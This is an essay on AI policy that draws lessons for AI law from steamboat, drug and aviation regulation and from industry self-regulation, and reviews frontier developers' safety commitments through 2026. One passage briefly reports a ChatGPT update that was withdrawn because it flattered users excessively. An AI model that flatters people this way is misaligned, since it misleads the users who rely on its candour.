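Most of this evidence supports binding rules for reasons other than competitive pressure. Employers neglected safety when accidents cost them little, and they often improved when they had to pay for accidents or faced inspections. Supporters of AI rules can fairly use this record to argue for liability and inspection, but it is weak evidence that competition keeps AI developers from being careful.

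## Steamboats, medicines and aircraft: what made binding rules effective

Supporters of AI rules often point to product safety law, which protects customers who can't inspect a boiler, a pill or a wing themselves. Amodei, for example, proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. American steamboats, medicines and airliners all became safer under regulation, but the first national laws on steamboats and medicines did little. Congress wrote the failed and successful laws in each industry to address the same danger, so comparing them can help show what made rules effective.

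### Inspectors who competed for fees

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. That July Congress passed its first steamboat safety act, which required every hull to be inspected yearly and the boilers every six months.

Mashaw (2008) explains in *Administration and "The Democracy"* why the act failed. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, but many judges lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. The act didn't define a sound boiler. Owners paid the inspector $5 for the hull and $5 for the boilers, so inspectors competed for business, and a boat that passed through several districts could use the most lenient inspector. Mashaw calls this a "regulatory race to the bottom". An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor could create the same problem.

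The act also relied on punishment. A captain or engineer whose negligence killed someone could face a manslaughter charge, and courts had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner rebutted it. In ten years prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine. Six of the nine offenders later escaped some or all of the penalty. Some of the technical rules were also bad. One required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

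A second act, in 1852, changed who inspected the boats and what they looked for. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw local specialists in hulls and boilers. The local inspectors received fixed pay, and the owners' fees went to the Treasury. Each year the local inspectors pumped water into the boilers at one and a half times the permitted working pressure, so that a weak plate would leak or split without a steam explosion. Boilers also needed a safety valve in a locked cage, so that a captain in a hurry couldn't hold it shut. Engineers and pilots needed licences, which the inspectors could withdraw. Inspectors in one district couldn't weaken a repair order made in another.

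The inspectors used these powers quickly. In March 1853, after a collision in fog, the Cincinnati board suspended pilots' licences because the pilots hadn't sounded their bells and whistles at least every two minutes. The supervising inspectors had adopted that rule only four months earlier.

Some owners had wanted the government to license engineers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, suggest that licensing may have freed owners from a prisoner's dilemma in which each had a reason to hire unqualified men. They also suggest that owners may instead have wanted to shift the cost of training and selection onto the government and the engineers. Owners of boats the act didn't cover later asked for inspections anyway, and insurers preferred inspected boats, which suggests that the certificate also helped customers who couldn't judge a boiler.

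### Counting the lives saved

The inspectors reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years after the 1852 act, down 80% from 1,571 in the five years before it. But Mashaw points out that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s counted almost twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier figure is also twice the true one, the fall is about 60%.

The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) gives a smaller fall of 35% over eight years. It also reports that deaths fell from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million after 30 years, but boats and boilers changed a great deal in that time.

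To adjust for traffic on the western rivers, Langlois and colleagues divide the number of explosions and the number of resulting deaths by the total distance that passengers and crew travelled. The figures here are averages of their yearly rates.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 to 1829 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833 to 1837 | 23 | 221 |
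| 1839 to 1843 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848 to 1852 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853 to 1857 | 2 | 19 |

Langlois and colleagues find no separate effect of the first act, passed in 1838, on explosions. The explosion rate more than halved between the years just before 1838 and the years just after, but it had also roughly halved in the previous eight years without any federal law.

The 1852 steamboat act does seem to have reduced explosions. After allowing for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding, the estimated explosion rate is about 65% lower from 1853 onwards. The same calculation shows no significant effect if the act is assumed to date from 1848 or 1850. The rate projected for 1860 without the act is still higher than the actual rate in 1853, so the act seems to have brought forward by at least seven years an improvement that was already coming.

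Some of the credit may belong to a pump, widely adopted just before 1852, that kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked. Research also helped. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, and its team blew up test boilers in a quarry. Few boatmen saw the results until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from them. Langlois and colleagues think this research may have done more for safety than the regulations.

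Congress left freight boats, ferries and tugs under the 1838 rules. Comparing boats covered by the later act with exempt boats that had similar boilers could help separate the act's effect from the effects of better pumps and wider knowledge.

The 1852 act doesn't seem to have cost the industry much. Travel on the western rivers grew by 36% between 1852 and 1860, although it might have grown faster without the act.

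### What the steamboat acts teach about AI law

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, compares the steamboat acts with S.B. 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It argues that the 1838 act failed because it was vague, and that the 1852 act was precise but lacked a central authority until Congress created the Steamboat Inspection Service in 1871. It concludes that AI law needs technical precision, a central agency, and control over how people use the technology as well as how companies build it.

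Mashaw's history supports only part of this. The 1852 act was much more detailed than the first, but it worked partly because the supervising inspectors, meeting as a national board, could add to it. They set a boiler's permitted pressure according to its diameter, required instructions for using life preservers in every cabin, and banned life preservers filled with cork dust. Congress ignored their requests to amend the act. The note criticises S.B. 1047 for leaving technical details to a government agency and a new board, but steamboat passengers benefited when Congress did that in 1852. Congress's mistake in 1838 was leaving the details to unqualified, unsupervised part-timers.

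The 1871 act added a supervising inspector-general, who, according to *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, was in charge of administering the steamboat laws, but enforcement problems remained. In 1904 the steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York and more than 1,000 people died, many of them wearing rotten life preservers that an inspector had passed weeks before. In an order included in the disaster report, which the U.S. Coast Guard reproduces, the president conceded that the head of the service had to rely chiefly on "the fidelity and energy of the local heads".

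Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained in 1853 that many accidents had happened under the new law, and repeated the magazine's earlier warning that everything depended on the inspectors. In a letter the magazine printed as *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer alleged that the new president had replaced able supervising inspectors with men who couldn't stop an engine "to save their lives". Licensed pilots could also abuse the licensing system. Mashaw recounts Mark Twain's story that every new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so the pilots' association could keep newcomers out once every licensed pilot had joined.

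The best-known history of the acts is a 1966 article by John G. Burke, who argued that boiler explosions persuaded Americans to accept federal control over private business. Langlois and colleagues object that he took the failure of the unregulated system for granted, when boats were becoming safer. Mashaw finds little evidence for Burke's claim that many people doubted Congress's constitutional power to act. The 1852 act still appears to have prevented explosions, which suggests that owners' self-interest was not enough. But steamboats are a poor example of a trade that was growing more dangerous until it was regulated.

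### Medicines: who has to prove what

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, the first federal drug law, followed magazine exposés of patent medicines and Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpackers. It made companies list certain dangerous ingredients, such as opium and alcohol, and banned false labels. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered false statements about what a medicine contained, but not about what it cured. Companies didn't have to test anything before selling it. Government chemists had to find a bad product on the market and prove in court that it broke the law.

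In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested poison wasn't in itself illegal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

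The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 moved the burden of proof to drug companies, which had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, or 180 if it asked for more time, the company could sell the drug.

Thalidomide, a sedative, tested this law in 1960. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the American company that its application was incomplete, which kept the drug off the market long enough for doctors abroad to link it to birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for supposed trials. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA's explicit approval, patients' consent to take part in trials and, for the first time, good evidence that a new drug worked. Because the problem with thalidomide was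 its danger, the case is better evidence for the 1938 safety review than for the requirement to show that a drug works, the most disputed part of the 1962 law.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the 1962 law had cost consumers. About 42 new drugs a year had reached the American market between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year did between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman blamed the law for the difference, roughly 200 drugs over the eight years. He thought it had denied patients many useful treatments while preventing little waste, because buyers had spent little on useless new drugs before 1962. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

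Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had peaked in 1959 and was already falling, possibly because chemists had exhausted the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which didn't have the same law. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The American law can't have caused the decline that both countries shared, but the further twofold fall in the United States remains unexplained, which supports a smaller version of his claim.

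Another reply is that the missing drugs may not have mattered much. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, told Congress in 1974 that important new drugs had continued to appear at a fairly steady rate, though his agency had an interest in that conclusion. Useless drugs also seem to have been common before 1962. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products introduced under the 1938 law, it found more than 1,000 ineffective. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated the waste, although many of these products were combinations or copies, so this doesn't mean that a third of new discoveries were worthless.

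The dispute is hard to settle because the two kinds of mistake leave different evidence. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, doctors can identify the victims, but if it delays a drug that would have saved 1,000 people a year, nobody can say which patients would have lived. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to delay too much, and a regulator that approves AI models would have the same incentive.

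### Aircraft and the investigation of accidents

Aviation companies wanted federal regulation early, partly to reassure nervous passengers. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let the Commerce Department license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. After further collisions, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), giving it control over both air traffic and safety rules.

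To get an aircraft certified, a manufacturer must first show through calculations, ground tests and test flights that its design meets the FAA's standards. It must then show that its factory can reproduce the design reliably, and each aircraft needs its own certificate. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

Flying has become far safer since then. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. This improvement can't be credited to the 1958 act itself, because the figures begin ten years later and cover many countries.

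Much of the improvement came from engineering, including jet engines that failed less often than piston engines. But engineers often knew what to fix because investigators had published their findings. After two British Comet jets broke up in 1954, investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until the metal cracked, then published the result for other manufacturers to use. After an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. A few airlines had already begun to fit the device. In a case like this, nobody can neatly divide the credit among the engineers, the investigators and the rule.

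The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has been fully independent of the FAA since 1975. It can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft, but it publishes its findings and can criticise the FAA. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI developers have less reason to be this open if a report mainly helps their rivals or someone who is suing them.

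Certification costs money and can also reduce safety. Approval of new light aircraft and equipment became so expensive that many owners kept flying old designs. In December 2016 the FAA therefore replaced many of its design requirements for light aircraft with performance goals, which manufacturers can meet in different ways. The steamboat inspectors had also preferred performance goals, because they didn't want to give one inventor's device a monopoly.

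### The 737 MAX

In 2011 American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, which was offering a more fuel-efficient A320. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training.

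The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time. During testing Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA engineers responsible for assessing it didn't get a full account of the change. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

By then the FAA had delegated most of the certification work, including 79 of 91 certification plans by late 2016, to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Some delegation was unavoidable because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. But Boeing paid them and wanted the aircraft approved quickly, so they were in a similar position to the fee-paid steamboat inspectors.

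In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days after that. The 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

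Boeing and Airbus both needed certificates, so a binding rule covered both rivals in this race. The rule stopped them from selling uncertified aircraft, but Boeing still had a reason to tell the regulator less and to avoid changes that would require training. The effectiveness of a common safety standard therefore depends on the people who check compliance. Congress acknowledged this in 2020, when it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

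### A man with a red flag

Opponents of regulation like to cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, which could weigh 14 tons and frighten horses. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade also lobbied for limits on a competitor.

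The act made no exception for lighter vehicles, so motor cars of about a ton were treated like traction engines when they appeared. Parliament didn't exempt light vehicles until 1896, when it raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. According to the note, a common view is that Britain lost its early lead in cars because of this three-decade delay.

That probably overstates the damage. Parliament dropped the national requirement for the flag in 1878, although someone still had to walk ahead. Karl Benz didn't patent his petrol car until 1886, so the act held back the modern car for about ten years, not thirty. By 1913 Britain was making more cars than Germany, though fewer than France and far fewer than the United States. The act may have seriously delayed British carmakers without determining which country led the industry.

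The red flag law also shows how a law can go wrong by describing a machine instead of the danger. It covered too much as technology improved, whereas S.B. 1047 would have covered too little. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The note cites a projection that a training run of that size would cost $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029, so an equally large model would no longer have been covered once computing became cheaper.

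### What the working rules had in common

| Law | Who checked | Power to stop use | Next major reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Part-timers whom owners paid | Refusal of a certificate | 14 years later |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Specialists on fixed pay | Refusal or withdrawal of certificates and licences | 19 years later, with new board rules in between |
| Medicines, 1906 | Government chemists | Seizure after sale | 32 years later |
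| Medicines, 1938 | FDA scientists and doctors | Refusal before sale | 24 years later |
| Aircraft, 1958 | FAA staff and manufacturers' employees | Refusal of a certificate, or grounding | Frequent rule changes |

Two of these cases help show what made rules effective. Between 1906 and 1938, the drug regulators had scientific expertise and didn't depend on the companies for their pay, but they lacked the power to demand evidence before a sale. More expertise alone wouldn't have stopped Massengill. In the 737 MAX case, the FAA had experts, accident data and the power to ground the aircraft. The main failures were that Boeing's own employees did much of the checking, important information didn't reach the regulator, and the FAA was slow to use its power after the first crash.

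The steamboat acts are less helpful here, because Congress changed the inspectors, their pay, the tests and the licences at once. We can't tell whether fixed pay would have been enough without pressure tests. The acts do show the value of letting a regulator revise technical rules itself, since the inspectors changed theirs repeatedly without Congress acting. The red flag law had no regulator with that power, so carmakers had to wait for Parliament to change it.

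### The problem of favourable cases

Citing only industries where regulation seems to have worked, such as aviation and medicines, can mislead even if each example is accurate. Suppose safety laws greatly reduced deaths in three industries out of ten, and everyone remembers those three. A supporter could then list three successes even though most such laws had failed.

There is a similar bias within each industry, because supporters usually describe the law that finally worked and leave out the ones before it. American steamboat passengers waited 14 years after the first federal law for a better one, and buyers of medicine waited 32. The modern FAA is the result of almost a century of revision, so it is a poor guide to how well a first AI law would work.

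A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at the results. A researcher could list every safety law one country passed for new technologies over, say, fifty years, then track how accidents, prices and new products changed under each. The list would include laws that nobody enforced and technologies that companies abandoned because of the rules. The researcher would also need to study dangerous technologies that the country did not regulate, since some of those may have become safer just as quickly.

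## Whether voluntary agreement can replace law

If AI developers can keep safety promises to each other, they don't need a law to end a race between them. Other industries have tried voluntary agreements, with very different results. American chemical companies wrote a code and hardly enforced it, nuclear operators inspected each other, backed by a public regulator, and clothing brands in Bangladesh signed a contract that unions could enforce. The differences between these cases suggest what self-regulation needs in order to work, though three cases are too few to show how often it does.

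### A chemical code without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared that the public would blame all of them for the next disaster. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian producers had started three years earlier. Every member had to accept its principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as pollution, process safety and transport. But members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association apparently expelled no one for failing to comply in the programme's first decade.

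In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members' plants improved faster than other plants between 1987 and 1996. They used the reports of toxic releases that federal law required from larger plants, weighted each release by how poisonous the chemical was, and compared each plant with an estimate of normal emissions for its size and industry. Members improved no faster against that benchmark, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies with relatively dirty plants also seem to have been more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's good name.

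That makes a simple comparison unfair, since a company that joins because it has a pollution problem may differ from outsiders in other ways. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from these differences. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members were roughly three and a half years behind similar non-members.

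The same two economists' other paper from 2013, on industrial accidents, found that Responsible Care cut accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. Critics of self-regulation who cite the pollution result seldom mention this one. Both findings can be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes headlines that hurt the whole industry, whereas air pollution falls mostly on neighbours who may never notice it. If that is the explanation, the code worked where members already had a strong interest in being careful. A similar code for AI might do more to stop models from damaging their developers' own systems than to stop criminals from using them against strangers.

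### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 gave nuclear operators the same fear of being blamed for each other's accidents. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees called his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

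INPO sent teams that included engineers borrowed from other utilities to watch each plant at work for about two weeks. It graded the plants from 1 to 5, then showed the grades to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. The head of a badly run utility had to sit among people who knew his plant was endangering theirs. Bad grades could also raise a utility's premiums, since the industry's mutual insurer took them into account.

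Embarrassment and premiums weren't always enough to make utilities improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a blunt letter about its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees regards the NRC as essential to INPO's influence, because a utility that ignored its peers risked action by an agency that could close its reactor.

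Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. This decline cannot all be attributed to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there were no American reactors outside INPO for comparison.

A bigger difficulty in applying self-regulation's best-known success to AI is that the utilities hardly competed with each other. Most had a local monopoly, and state regulators let them recover approved costs from their customers. A utility therefore lost no business by showing another how to run a reactor more safely.

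The operators could also be frank because INPO kept its reports confidential. When a campaign group asked the NRC for its copies, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. AI developers would probably be franker under the same arrangement, but customers and legislators would have to rely on the inspectors' account of the results.

### A contract that unions could enforce

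In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western brands had relied for years on private audits of their suppliers, and auditors had visited factories in that building without reporting that it was unsafe.

Within weeks, clothing brands and two international unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. Each brand agreed to let independent engineers inspect its suppliers and publish the results, to help make repairs affordable, and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke the agreement, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. In 2016 the unions brought claims against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague.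 Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

By 2018 the Accord's inspectors reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Many members of a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, were North American brands that had declined to sign the Accord. The Alliance gave unions no such right to arbitration, yet it reported 93% by the end of that year. This suggests that arbitration may have mattered less than the Accord's supporters think. But some factories supplied brands in both schemes and had to satisfy the stricter one anyway. Both schemes also cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs, which factory owners probably feared more than arbitration.

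A contract can thus deter a hasty developer as well as a law can, provided the damages equal the fine. But someone has to detect the haste, and someone has to be able to collect the damages. Responsible Care had neither outside inspectors nor penalties for failing. INPO and the Accord had both, and each could call on an authority that its members didn't control.

### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, can achieve some of what binding rules would. He expects companies to face pressure from recruits and customers. He also expects competitors to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of the industry.

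Competition improves safety when customers can see the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users complained that the model flattered them absurdly. If one company had solved that problem and the others hadn't, it would have won customers.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepts this but objects that pressure on companies to be safer doesn't ensure that all of them act safely. The remaining difficulty, which he calls the adoption problem, is getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. His example is the safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Meta followed 17 months later. The race to the top may have had even less effect than this delay suggests, because Meta published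 its framework just before a deadline it had accepted at an international summit and may have been responding more to the deadline than to Anthropic's example.

Adler's objection matters most for dangers that a single developer can cause, because a criminal who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model without good safeguards. Adler therefore wants a race to the top alongside a legal minimum, and Amodei seems to agree, since he has asked for legislation.

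### What the developers have promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

Twelve of the 20 companies had published something by about the deadline, according to a count by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. xAI had published only a draft, which it did not finish until August. Google took several weeks to publish the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model in March 2025, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. These failures mostly involved late or incomplete documents. The promise to stop developing a dangerous model,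 which could cost a company far more money, is much harder to test because each company sets its own limits and judges whether its models have crossed them.

Some companies also made their promises depend partly on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

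Such a clause makes sense for a developer in the assurance case, which wants to be careful only if others are. But it also means that one careless company can weaken everyone's safeguards. If developer A releases a dangerous model, B may relax its own precautions, and C can then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, so it could invoke the exception because it has misjudged what the rival is doing.

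Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its policy since 2023 had been to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. By late 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection, so the pledge was not quite as unconditional as people often say. The 2026 version removed the general commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. Mark, whose Effective Altruism Forum post proposes a supervised industry regulator, quotes the company's explanation that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

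The best single piece of evidence that promises between AI developers don't hold is that Anthropic, which had argued most publicly for such a promise, gave it up and cited its competitors as the reason. Anthropic did change the policy openly instead of quietly breaking it, and it has since delayed models without being obliged to. But a competitor still can't rely on a promise that the company may rewrite as soon as keeping it puts it at a disadvantage.

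Anthropic's latest promise is that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait doesn't cover safety research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promise, because the company decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment, and it may want to start small. But the legal wait it asks for is at least four times as long, which is what one would expect from a company that fears falling behind competitors if it acts alone.

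The White House Accord of September 2026 brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed new AI regulation. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. A company could meet all these dates by choosing a lenient auditor and writing weak standards. The 1838 steamboat act had the same weakness, because owners chose and paid their inspectors, but it did require steamboats to have a certificate to sail.

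In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go badly wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments haven't signed, and that it is unclear how the promises will be enforced. On 4 December, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Executives from six large AI companies attended, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system.

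| Promise | What it required | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Weakened in February 2026 |
| Seoul, 2024: frameworks | Publish by February 2025 | Kept by many signatories, some of them late |
| Seoul, 2024: risk limits | Don't develop or deploy above them | No clear public test |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Keep safeguards unless a rival lacks them | Exception apparently never used |
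| White House Accord, 2026 | Controls, auditor and board review | First deadlines still to come |
| Paris call, 2026 | Outside tests, warnings and shutdowns | Too new to test |

Developers have mostly kept their promises to publish documents. They have either weakened their promise to stop work or never had it tested in a way outsiders could see. This record resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. However, it covers only a little over three years, and INPO's members also took time to accept inspection.

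### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation can appeal to companies' self-interest. City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, relies on the work of Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, who argues that companies govern themselves partly because effective self-regulation makes government regulation less likely. If so, voluntary rules can be in a company's interest even if they burden it.

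His second argument is that law changes too slowly. Congress takes a long time to act and technical definitions go out of date, so "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". The red flag law for cars and the computing threshold in California's vetoed AI bill support this. He adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' power to interpret and enforce the law. An agency that wrote detailed AI rules today could spend years defending them in court, while an industry body could revise its rules at its next meeting.

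Expertise is another advantage. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, which pay far more than the government. Mark suggests that an industry-funded regulator could pay market salaries and borrow safety researchers from the developers to help write audit rules. INPO's inspection teams worked in much the same way.

These are good arguments for letting the industry write technical standards, but they don't show that companies will obey the standards when doing so hurts their business. If companies regulate themselves to keep the government out, as Gavoor's first argument holds, they have less reason to continue once the threat of a law has passed. That threat is now considerable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives in January, and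 that more than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The companies' behaviour this winter may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave under a Congress that had lost interest.

### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The most ambitious proposal for self-regulation comes from Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The new body would test the most powerful models before release. Developers would pay for it, and independent experts and people from open-source AI would help run it.

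FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. A broker that finds the rules too expensive therefore can't simply leave and carry on trading. FINRA can fine its members or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

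Even this arrangement needed the public regulator to step in. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, both owned the market and policed the dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to police them properly, and the association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement.

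Plans for AI standards have moved from federal oversight towards agreement among companies. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

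In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors and specify how developers should carry out their earlier promises. The companies hadn't decided how membership would work or whether the authority would run its own tests. They didn't expect it to assess Meta or most open-source developers at first. They don't appear to have launched it by early December.

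Critics have attacked the idea for opposite reasons. In August Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He said it would be a government regulator in disguise and that waiting for its approval would let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic, quotes him as calling the word "self" in self-regulatory "a total fig leaf". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries instead that the industry would be policing itself. He accepts that there is a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to help set.

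Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*, he doesn't dispute that AI needs rules but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, so it doesn't object to every joint promise.

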